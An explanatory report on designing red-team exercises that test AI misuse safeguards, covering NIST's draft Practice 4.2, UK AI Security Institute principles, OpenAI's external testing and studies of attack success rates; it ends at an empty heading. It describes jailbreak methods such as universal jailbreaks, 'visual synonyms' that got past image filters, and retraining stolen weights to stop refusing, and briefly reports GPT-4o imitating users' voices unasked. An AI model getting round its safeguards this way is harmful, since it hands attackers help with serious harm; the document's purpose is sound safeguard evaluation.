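# Designing red-team exercises for AI misuse: goals, incentives, independence and access

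## What a misuse red-team exercise is

A misuse red-team exercise is a test in which people try to get an AI model to help with serious harm despite its protections, so that the model's developer learns how well those protections work. These people are called the red team, a name AI developers took from military exercises and cybersecurity. They work with the developer's permission, follow rules that keep dangerous material contained, and report how they got past the protections. Some teams use AI systems to help them.

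Misuse means a person deliberately using an AI model to cause harm, so it excludes accidents. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes scenarios in which a model helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and scenarios in which it is used to produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of real people.

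Safeguards are the measures developers use to try to prevent misuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate programs, scan requests and answers and block the ones they flag. Developers also monitor accounts for suspicious use and ban people who keep trying to get harmful help.

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. NIST describes safeguards as often brittle, since a model trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply once someone rewords the request or adds text to it. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats the safeguards on nearly all harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that every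 system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*. Its testers now needed longer to find universal jailbreaks, which had once taken them minutes.

A threat actor is the kind of attacker that an exercise simulates, defined by skill, money, time and access. Most people reach a commercial model through an app or an API, the interface through which outside users send requests to the model. The model and its safeguards then run on machines the developer controls. Someone who has the weights, the numerical parameters that define the model, can run it on other hardware without the classifiers and retrain it until it stops refusing. NIST classifies jailbreaking as "unauthorized use", the abuse of access that a person legitimately has, and the theft of weights as "unauthorized access". A misuse red team looks for jailbreaks,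 so a developer that fears theft also needs cybersecurity testers.

### Testing the safeguards and testing the model

A capability test measures what a model can do when unrestricted. Testers often run it on the pre-mitigation model, the version before safeguards are added, which answers all requests. NIST covers these tests in Practice 4.1 and advises evaluators to get the best performance they can by adjusting prompts, building software around the model or fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). The result helps the developer estimate uplift, which is how much using the model increases a threat actor's chance of causing harm. A safeguard test, covered in Practice 4.2, measures whether an attacker can get past the protected model's safeguards.

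Neither result means much alone. If the unprotected model gives a novice no uplift, a successful jailbreak matters little beyond embarrassing the developer. If it gives a great deal, safety depends mostly on the safeguards, and the developer needs good evidence that they work. Suppose a red team asks a protected model for help with a dangerous procedure and gets a poor answer. The safeguards may have degraded the answer, or the model may be incapable of a better one. The team can't tell which until someone tries the same request on the unprotected model.

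Even together, the two results do not measure risk. NIST points out that harming the public usually takes a chain of tasks. A model may help with only some of them, and controls on physical materials can matter more than anything the model supplies.

The findings inform the developer's decision about release. Under NIST's Practices 5.1 to 5.3, the developer gathers evidence that its safeguards work before relying on them, and considers another round of red-teaming if it adds new ones. If it cannot adequately manage the remaining risk, it decides whether to change or delay the release.

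### Practice 4.2, recommendation by recommendation

Practice 4.2 bears the title "Red-team safeguards". NIST wrote its nine recommendations mainly for the company that first builds a model.

1. The developer sets a goal beforehand, and a team with adequate resources tries to reach it in a realistic deployment context. Where the real goal would be dangerous or unlawful to pursue, the team can work on a proxy task, a safer task in its place. The proxy should be at least as easy to achieve as the real outcome, counting both the difficulty of the task itself and whatever difficulty the safeguards add. Otherwise a team could fail at the proxy while a real attacker succeeded at the real thing.

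2. The developer chooses people for their ability to succeed. Relevant factors are expertise in the domain, independence from the developer, diversity of perspectives, and freedom from incentives that conflict with the goal. An employee whose bonus depends on an on-time launch has such a conflict.

3. The team gets a clearly defined task and a metric for success, with incentives and accountability for completing it. Taking away bad incentives is therefore not enough. Somebody on the team should gain when the safeguards fail.

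4. The developer compares the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the threat actor. An attacker may have months where a team has a fortnight. To make up for a gap like that, the developer can ease the team's job, for example by giving it more access to the model or by dividing a complex task into pieces.

5. The team has at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have, and the developer makes explicit what the team does not know about the design of the safeguards.

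6. The developer removes institutional and legal obstacles where it can, for instance by waiving its terms of service and legal liability. Such waivers exist. In slides from March, NIST (2026) includes a waiver of terms of service "in order to jailbreak and probe for security issues" among the features of its agreements with leading AI companies.

7. The developer considers each level of access that a threat actor might have, from limited use of an API to direct possession of the code and weights, and works out the lowest level at which the team reaches its goal. There may be no such level.

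8. The developer considers testing the model without safeguards, the model with safeguards, and the model inside a finished product. A comparison of the three separates what the safeguards contribute from what the product adds or undoes.

9. The developer takes account of what may become public about getting round the safeguards. It matters whether the developer hears of a flaw before the public does, and whether it can fix the flaw quickly. A jailbreak that costs an expert weeks of work may cost a novice a few minutes to copy from a web page, and once people have downloaded a model's weights the developer has little power to repair the copies.

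NIST also says the developer should record the risks each exercise addresses, its goal, the team's composition and expertise, and the resources, access and time the team had. The record should include a summary of the results and the team's own interpretation of them. That interpretation is probably valuable, since only the testers know whether they stopped for lack of ideas or lack of time.

Practice 4.2 gives no numbers, such as a pass mark, a minimum team size or a rate of pay. Some of its recommendations also conflict. Recommendation 1 calls for a realistic deployment context, but recommendation 4 allows the team extra access, which may let it break safeguards that would have stopped the attacker it stands in for. NIST tolerates this because extra help is a rough way to compensate for difficulties that the guidelines list elsewhere as unsolved. A company may be unable to reproduce a malicious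 actor's time, resources or niche expertise, and a fully realistic imitation may be too dangerous or unethical.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, commented on the first draft (CDT, 2024). It wanted red teams to include subject experts, know the common methods of bypassing safeguards, and test in realistic deployment environments. Practice 4.2 in the second draft covers expertise and realistic deployment but does not mention teaching bypass methods. This omission could matter because a team of excellent biologists who have never jailbroken a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with the safeguards.

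Some developers already give red-teamers access that ordinary users don't have. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute between May and August 2025 to red-team GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute's researchers unreleased prototypes of its safeguard systems, test models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models.

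### What became of the draft

NIST has not finalised the guidelines and does not appear to have formally replaced or withdrawn them. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second draft on 15 January 2025, about six months after the first, and invited comments until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert, an independent tracker, lists the close of that comment period as the last event in its entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

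NIST still had the document on its list of current drafts on 2 March 2026. This is only weak evidence that the draft is still active, since the same list includes the July 2024 version, which the second draft superseded, and drafts on other subjects from as far back as 2019. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business, also reported that NIST planned to use the draft as one basis for a series of security "overlays", which are sets of controls for AI systems.

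The signs that NIST has neglected AI 800-1, its misuse guidelines, are stronger. In the March 2026 slides, NIST staff listed their AI evaluation guidelines, including AI 800-2, 800-3, 800-4 and two further sets to come, but did not mention AI 800-1. AI 800-2 is no substitute because, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers only automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. A NIST news list that runs to at least August 2026 also shows no final version of AI 800-1.

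The office behind the draft has since changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and its web page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its remit still includes voluntary guidelines and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, so it could revive the draft. For now, Practice 4.2 is best read as a careful, voluntary checklist from a dormant draft. Developers can also use principles from the UK AI Security Institute.

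### An invented example

Four choices largely determine what an exercise can find: its goal and the red team's pay, independence and access. In an invented example, a developer is about to offer a new model through an API. The threat actor is a lone novice with less than $30,000. The test set has 40 harmful requests covering the stages of a plan to cause serious harm, from background knowledge to troubleshooting. The developer has not yet made any of the four choices.

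Suppose the safeguards have one serious weakness. An experienced tester needs about 30 hours to find it, and exploiting it then gets 34 of the 40 requests answered. The model and its safeguards stay the same throughout.

A red team's goal affects whether the safeguards pass. Suppose the team has 40 harmful requests, and on the first afternoon a tester finds a trick that gets one of them answered. If the task is to get any one harmful answer, the developer records a failure. If the task is to get at least 30 of the 40 requests answered by one method, the trick doesn't count, and the safeguards pass until someone finds a method that works on that many, which might take 30 hours.

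Pay can change the result of the exercise even if the goal stays at 30 answers. Testers on a flat fee for ten hours' work have good reason to stop once they have tried the known tricks and written up their notes, so the safeguards pass again. If the testers are instead offered a large bounty, which is a payment for a successful attack that they report, one of them may keep working past the thirtieth hour and get through the safeguards.

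Now suppose the team finds the method, but nine of its 34 answers are incomplete, and someone has to decide whether those nine would help an attacker. A grader who helped build the safeguards, with the launch a week away, may honestly judge them useless. That leaves 25 answers, which is short of the goal, so the safeguards pass. An outside grader with no stake in the launch may count all 34, and the safeguards would then fail. The verdict depends on the grader's independence, even though both graders are honest.

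Access can also change the result. Testers on ordinary accounts may be banned every few hours and run out of time before they find the weakness. Testers whose accounts are exempt from bans, and who can see when a classifier fires, might find it in ten hours. With the weights, they could retrain the model to stop refusing, run it without classifiers and get all 40 requests answered. That last result would be alarming if the developer planned to publish the weights or expected someone to steal them. It is much less relevant to a novice who can only use the API. Bans are a real obstacle for that novice, though a smaller one if somebody else posts the working method online.

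## Three views of what red teaming should deliver

People who run or study red teams disagree about what an exercise should deliver, and a developer's choices about the goal, pay, independence and access depend on what it wants. Some want a measurement, in which testers make a serious attempt to break a fixed requirement and the result informs a decision. Others want discoveries, and give experts room to explore because nobody can list a new model's risks in advance. A third group doubts that red teaming, as companies have practised it, proves much.

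Professional background seems to explain some of the disagreement. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets (collections of prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour). The practitioners' disciplines shaped whether they saw the work as exploration or classification.

### Red teaming as measurement

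The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from February 2025, is the clearest statement of the measurement view. It argues that clear problem statements and agreed evaluations have often sped up progress in machine learning, and the institute expects them to do the same for safeguards. When it published the document, the institute had already tested the safeguards of several advanced models itself. A shorter companion post, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, describes five steps for developers.

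The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve. It can do this by turning each rule for users in its usage policy into a requirement on the safeguards. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "The safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". The developer, rather than the user, is at fault if this requirement fails, and a red team can test whether it does. The statement should also name the threat actors and any assumptions. For the invented developer with 40 test requests, it might read "A lone novice with API access and less than $30,000 cannot use any one method to get 30 of the 40 requests answered".

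Next the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use, which the institute sorts into three kinds. System safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep threat actors from reaching the model, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures working over time. The scheme doesn't cover protection against theft of the model.

In the third step, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. Besides red teaming, the developer can run existing sets of harmful prompts against the model or have AI systems search for weaknesses. A red team may attack all the safeguards together, which is closer to what a real attacker faces, or one at a time, which helps the developer see which ones are effective. The institute considers third parties important, either for gathering evidence, as a red-teaming firm or bounty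 platform would, or for assessing evidence the developer has gathered.

The fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks keep appearing and safeguards that were sufficient at launch may become insufficient. Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The AI Security Institute sees value in asking outsiders to criticise this justification and in publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of such a justification, which it calls a safety case.

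Much of the scheme's value comes from having the developer write down its requirement before testing. That makes it harder for the developer to decide, after the team has found a working jailbreak and with a launch date approaching, that the jailbreak doesn't count. A pass still means little unless the team is as capable as the attacker.

The scheme has an obvious weakness in that the developer derives the requirement from its own policies and commitments, so a developer with undemanding policies can set a low requirement and honestly meet it. Outside reviewers may object, but they see the justification at the end, when the requirement is hardest to change.

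### Red teaming as discovery

OpenAI has brought in outside experts to probe its major models since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe how and why it does this in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. They argue that when a model gains a new ability, there may be no reliable benchmark for the risks, and people may not have enough experience with the system to know what a good benchmark would measure, so someone has to use the system to find out.

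Their best example is GPT-4o, a model that holds spoken conversations. Testers found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A list of requirements drawn from usage policies would probably not have covered this, since no user was breaking a rule. Testers can also use the same method to find ways to misuse a model. With DALL-E, they found that "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones, got past the defences against sexually explicit images. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

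OpenAI chooses testers based on what it does not yet know about a model. Its staff usually pick the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results, and the experts then narrow or widen them. Ideally, each area comes with a starting hypothesis about what could go wrong, who would cause it and who would be harmed. For GPT-4, a text model, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For DALL-E 3, it looked more for people who understood misleading images and biased depictions. Testers may be individual specialists, academic groups or professional red-teaming firms, and OpenAI also considers their languages, locations, ages and education.

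The guidance testers receive depends on the purpose of the exercise. Testers looking for unknown risks often get open-ended instructions, while more structured campaigns specify the domain, the threat actor and the format for reporting findings. The interface also affects what testers find. An API suits testers who want to automate requests, the consumer product shows how ordinary users will encounter the model, and a purpose-built platform can display several answers to one prompt side by side.

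Each tester records the prompts and answers, the category of problem, a risk level and the reasons for it. OpenAI staff then check whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave, so an exploratory exercise can change the standards for the model as well as test the model against them.

Ahmad and colleagues want red-team findings to remain useful after the campaign ends, as they did for DALL-E 3. Open-ended testing exposed gaps in how the system handled misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts like the testers' own. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI therefore used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether that language model refused each bad request or rewrote it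 enough to comply with policy. The company could then repeat the test on later versions without hiring the experts again.

On this view, red teamers first discover weaknesses, then use them to build tests for measurement. These tests are still biased towards weaknesses already found. A later model might pass them all but fail on a trick no tester thought of, and the developer would need another round of exploration to find out.

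Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns are expensive and that their findings become outdated as the company updates the model. Testers may also gain an unfair advantage in research or business from seeing a model early, and as models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. In their conclusion, they call for red teaming to be paired with externally set thresholds and with accountability for the risks it finds, which is much of what people who favour measurement want.

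Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) leans toward the same view. It treats red teaming as a young practice for identifying risks, and advises teams to concentrate on harms that are likely to occur in the real world. It is becoming less clear whether humans must do this exploration. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI system trained to attack other models. The system substantially outperformed human red-teamers on a set of prompt-injection challenges, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The result may not apply to misuse, because prompt injection differs from a user seeking harmful help.

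### Doubts about what red teaming proves

The best-known sceptical study is now mainly a historical record. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined 104 research papers and six exercises from 2023 or earlier. Five each tested one company's system: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, and Anthropic's first Claude and Claude 2. The sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, where people attacked models from several companies.

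The six exercises were all called red teaming but had little else in common. One looked for threats to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Subject experts usually had plenty of time, and some used models without safeguards. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. With so little time, some kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce, and harder kinds may have gone untested. Only three exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, including one full set of 38,961 attacks, and none led to a complete published account of its cost.

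The research papers were no more uniform. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that the reviewers thought everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private data. Some researchers assumed an attacker who could only send prompts, while others assumed one who could tamper with the model's training. *Against the Achilles' Heel* (Lin et al., 2025), a later survey, organises the attack strategies in more than 120 papers into a taxonomy.

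All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suspected that conflicts of interest might keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while external teams might recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. They concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", a term for precautions that reassure people without making them much safer.

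The record of releases is weaker evidence than it first appears. A company that finds a problem, fixes it and then releases the model has used red teaming well, but companies often published too little for an outsider to tell whether the fix had worked. Six cases chosen from public reports also can't represent an industry that keeps much of its testing private. Feffer and colleagues acknowledged that companies might be using red teaming effectively behind closed doors. They also noted that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They objected to treating such an exercise as an assurance of safety.

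They proposed a bank of questions for teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover the model version, the threat the model faces, the threshold of acceptable risk, the testers' incentives and access, and who must fix what they find. NIST's draft and the AI Security Institute's principles now recommend that developers address much of this, so the complaint that no guidance exists is out of date. Both documents are voluntary, and developers may not follow them.

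Other critics have looked at why companies publicise red teaming. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes it as a way to reassure the public, governments and investors while the practice itself was still ill-defined. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further, arguing that companies acknowledge a danger and then point to red teaming as proof that they already have it under control. Both criticisms concern how companies use the results, and an exercise that serves as good publicity can still find serious flaws.

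Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on the 2024 study, made a more practical complaint in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They argued that AI red teams lack three things that cybersecurity teams developed over decades: realistic models of the attacker, shared rules that hold both sides accountable, and mature tools. A jailbreak researcher may spend weeks raising a success rate by a few points without asking whether an attacker could find the same content through a web search. Accountability is also weak. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from a model, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

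Sinha and colleagues propose treating AI red teaming as a branch of cybersecurity testing, with the developer and the red team agreeing on scope, assumed attacker, legal protection and disclosure before work starts. Opponents reply that AI is different in kind, and that borrowed rules would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in the model or in the software around it. But they accept one large difference, which is that programmers can often repair ordinary software with a small code change, while many known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix.

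Researchers who use red teaming to measure safety often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and treat a lower rate as a sign of a safer model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates are between things that are not comparable, or rest on measurements that do not capture what they are meant to.

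In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then ran eight automated graders from this literature on the same answers from two openly available models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. For one of the two attacks they tried, a human also labelled all 1,040 answers and found that the attack succeeded about equally often on both models, at 4.2 per cent for Llama-2 and 5.0 per cent for Llama-3. OpenAI's moderation tool put the rates at 3.5 and 7.7 per cent, which made Llama-3 look much weaker. The HarmBench benchmark's classifier put them at 4.4 and 1.9 per cent, which made Llama-3 look stronger, though that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

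The reasons were mundane. The moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, and the HarmBench classifier missed a lot of fake news. The eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human had labelled as successes. Large differences were consistent across graders, and all eight rated the second attack as far more effective than the first. The models were small and old, and the human labels came from one person, so the exact figures matter less than the warning to a developer whose result falls close to its pass mark.

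### Where the views part

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to set the goal in advance. A fixed goal lets a developer compare one result with the next and makes it harder to explain away a failure. But with a fixed goal, GPT-4o's testers would have had to ignore the voice imitation unless someone had thought to list it. A developer can explore first and set the goal afterwards, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3, but it still has to give the first testers instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that properties of the instructions predict how often attacks succeed.

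How to pay testers depends on the goal of the exercise. If the requirement is fixed, the developer can offer a bounty for breaking it, which encourages testers to keep trying. It is harder to set a price for a discovery that nobody has specified. Ahmad and colleagues mention prize contests as one way to find testers, but they discuss fair pay mainly as a protection for people who work with disturbing material every day. The crowdworkers in the 2024 study show what can go wrong when testers have little time and any harmful answer counts as a success. Feffer and colleagues suggested giving a crowdsourced team more time, more resources and freer instructions, a combination they had not seen anyone try.

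All three camps want outsiders involved, for different reasons. The AI Security Institute wants them to gather or check evidence. OpenAI values their specialist knowledge and the trust that comes from reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. Sceptics point out that a developer can ignore an outsider who has no power over the release. These reasons don't show that outsiders find more weaknesses than employees do. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues still listed the choice between internal and external teams as a question for future guidelines.

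A developer measuring its safeguards would start by giving testers the access a threat actor would have. For discovery, the right access changes as the model develops. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing before any safeguards are in place can reveal a model's basic risks early, but the findings may be obsolete by launch. Testing the released product covers every safeguard, including account enforcement, but the findings come after the public has the model. Sinha and colleagues would also test the surrounding software, because a real attacker will go for the weakest part of the system.

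The last disagreement is about what it means when a red team finds nothing. Suppose testers send 300 independent requests and none gets a harmful answer. If the safeguards fail on one request in 100, this clean result would occur only about 5 per cent of the time, so it is good evidence that the failure rate is lower. If they fail on one in 1,000, it would occur about 74 per cent of the time, and the developer has learned little. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) shows that, for a given standard of evidence, the lowest failure rate a clean result can rule out is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so ruling out a failure ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as many. A benchmark of modest size can therefore give strong evidence about common failures, but rare ones soon require too many tests to be practical.

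Human red-teamers learn from each refusal, so their requests aren't independent. Kaur extends the argument to them by asking how much more likely the team would be to succeed against weak safeguards than against strong ones. If a team would almost always break weak safeguards, its failure is strong evidence that the safeguards are strong. The hypothetical testers paid a flat fee for ten hours' work would almost never have found a weakness that takes 30 hours to find, so their finding nothing is hardly any evidence that the weakness isn't there.

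## Fixing the goal before testing starts

A developer fixes an exercise's goal by writing down what will count as breaking the safeguards before anyone attacks them. Suppose a developer's safeguards hold for 30 hours against a team trying to get answers to 30 of 40 prohibited requests, and a later version holds for 90 hours against an equally skilled team with the same goal. The safeguards have probably improved. If the second team had pursued a different goal, comparing the two times would not show whether they had.

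A fixed goal constrains the red team as well as the developer. Testers who have found nothing serious may want to fill their report with trivial findings, such as a rude poem or a textbook fact. That is harder to do once they have agreed on what counts as a finding.

Testers with a fixed goal may miss harms that nobody named beforehand. They might have missed GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, for example. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) points out that the list of harmful requests is also hard to write when there are many routes to the same kind of harm. The paper works through how a hypothetical developer could test its safeguards and argue that the remaining risk is low.

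Attackers change their habits too. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Over that year, attackers' use of AI shifted from phishing, which gets them into a network, towards finding valid accounts once inside. A goal built around phishing in March 2025 would have been partly out of date a year later.

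### Exploring first, measuring second

A developer can try to answer these objections by exploring first and fixing the goal afterwards, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3. NIST's draft allows this. It suggests letting experts run open-ended experiments on partly trained versions of the model, and it advises developers to plan how they will add new threats to their list.

Exploration helps with unnamed harms, but it also shows the developer where its safeguards are weak before it sets the goal. If the explorers easily got help with troubleshooting but never got a full plan, the developer will probably pass a test whose goal requires a full plan. It may not notice that it has chosen a goal that favors it. It can reduce this risk by basing the goal on what the threat actor would need, and by having someone who hasn't seen the exploratory results set the pass mark.

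The developer will also have repaired the weaknesses that the explorers found, so a second test built from the same prompts mostly checks the repairs. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiding the test requests, and the process for generating them, from the team that builds the safeguards. Benchmark makers face the same problem. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on those tests than on new questions. Scale therefore withheld the data for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with NIST's CAISSI.

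Testers will still come across harms outside the goal during the measurement stage. They can record these in a separate log, which the developer has to review but which doesn't affect the verdict on the current goal. With that log, exploring first seems the better order for a model with new abilities. The developer still has to decide what to tell the explorers, though, and that may affect what they find.

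### How instructions affect the results

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, published in November 2026, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the harm, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the system under attack, the allowed actions, the testers' roles, the evaluation method, the report format, limits on time and other resources, whether testers work simultaneously, and incentives. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

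The researchers then ran a simulation using five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of specificity, making 45 sets in all. For physical harm, the broad version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrow one also emphasized instructions for making the poison ricin. The other kinds were psychological harm and harm to autonomy, which in this scheme includes theft of intellectual property.

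An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set of instructions, and an automated method refined them. The researchers sent the attacks to five open-weight models, 22,500 in total, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model scored each response out of ten, and six or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Specificity, all harms together | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
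| Specificity, autonomy | Broad 19.2%, middle 18.9%, narrow 15.3% |
| Specificity, physical harm | Broad 14.6%, middle 13.1%, narrow 12.5% |
| Specificity, psychological harm | Broad 20.7%, middle 16.0%, narrow 22.7% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of harm | Without 14.4%, with 21.7% |
| Definitions of harm | Without 18.7%, with 15.1% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects, with length having the strongest and definitions the weakest. Long instructions did better than short ones in the raw figures, but short ones did better once the researchers adjusted for the other factors. The effects are modest, and by one common measure the four properties together explained about 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under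 attack.

Against GLM-5.2, which had strong safeguards against physical harm, broad instructions succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time and the ricin instructions 5.3 per cent. This probably isn't an argument for vague goals, because a broad instruction lets the attacker choose an easier harm, which counts the same in the success rate as a recipe for poison. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their rates mix harms of different severity. A fixed goal is meant to prevent lesser findings from inflating the results in this way.

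The evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker because the researchers did not vary these separately. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so any other difference between those texts could explain the results.

The researchers also repeated the work with an unnamed frontier model, one of the most advanced available. As a target, it resisted more attacks than the open models did. Specificity, examples and definitions still had significant effects on it, but length did not. As an attacker, it succeeded more often than the original attacker, and the effects of specificity and length remained significant. The effects of examples and definitions became significant only when the researchers' statistical model no longer allowed for other differences between the five texts. That makes the result hard to interpret, so the replication adds little support for those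 two effects.

All the attackers were AI agents, and nobody has tested whether the effects transfer to human teams. They may not, because Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a model's refusal training, which human testers don't have. Even so, a developer loses little by keeping its instructions the same from one exercise to the next and reporting them with the results. It can also define success precisely while leaving testers free to choose their methods.

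### What to write down

The record should cover the threat actor, the request set, the success threshold, the grader, the time budget, the stopping rule and the decision each result triggers. The AI Security Institute publishes a template of questions for developers that want help with a safeguard evaluation.

A description of the threat actor should state skill, money, time and access directly. Clymer and colleagues, for example, describe a novice who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends more than two weeks on a serious attempt. The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor guide to skill. In Anthropic's study, the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Their choice of chat window, API or coding tool was also unrelated to how dangerous they were. NIST adds that one ability may call for several descriptions,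 since a criminal group and a state would make different use of a model that finds software flaws.

The request set should cover every stage of the route to harm. Clymer and colleagues say that the share of requests at each stage should match what a malicious person would ask for, but this can leave few requests for the worst stages. Of the accounts Anthropic studied, 67.3 per cent used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and only 6.5 per cent used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. In a set of forty requests with roughly those proportions, only two or three would be about moving deeper into a network, and a developer may want more because this demands more of an attacker.

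The success threshold sets how many requests the team must get answered, how complete the answers must be and whether one method has to work for all of them. Clymer and colleagues let testers attempt requests in any order, so a team can pick the easiest ones. A real attacker needs answers in a useful order, so this rule gives the team an advantage and makes the test stricter for the safeguards. Another option is to score the team on the stage where it got the fewest answers, so that it can't succeed by getting only background questions answered.

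The developer should name the grader in advance, including the version if it is an AI model, because automated graders often disagree about which attacks succeeded. It should also check an AI grader against human experts. FedScoop reported that when Scale ran DualChem on about 30 models, the models' ratings of how dangerous the questions were often differed from the experts'.

The time budget sets how many hours each tester has, and the stopping rule sets when the exercise ends. Without a stopping rule, a developer could end the test while the safeguards were still holding, or a disappointed team could keep asking for another week. Either would make the result hard to compare with earlier ones.

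Finally, the developer commits to a response in case its safeguards turn out to be inadequate. NIST wants it to document the concrete steps it would take. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above a set limit. If the risk is on course to exceed the limit after release, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, and it would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause serious harm within days.

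### When a proxy task is valid

NIST's rule that a proxy be at least as easy as the real task reflects the consequences of each kind of mistake. A proxy that is too easy may lead the developer to spend money improving safeguards that were already good enough, while one that is too hard may lead the developer to release a dangerous model, believing it is safe.

A proxy can be too hard because the model has less knowledge of the substitute subject. The developer can check for this by trying the proxy requests on the pre-mitigation model.

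Safeguards may also treat the proxy subject and the real one differently. Suppose a classifier blocks 99 of every 100 requests on the proxy, because the developer trained it on many similar examples, but only 90 of every 100 on the real subject. An attacker would get ten times as many requests through as the red team did. If the developer had never trained the classifier on the proxy, the red team would get nearly everything it asked for, and the developer would learn nothing about its defences against the real harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer justify a proxy by showing that it trains its safeguards to refuse the proxy as thoroughly as the real subject.

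They also suggest using a few proxies to represent a whole category of harm. For malware, the developer could choose tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate programming. If users can't jailbreak the model into doing those, they probably can't get it to do the rest. This argument needs support from tests or expert judgement, since it fails if the safeguards are strongest on the chosen tasks.

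Testers may also be able to find the answers to proxy requests on the internet. This could spoil the exercise, depending on how the developer grades it.

### Three ways to grade submissions

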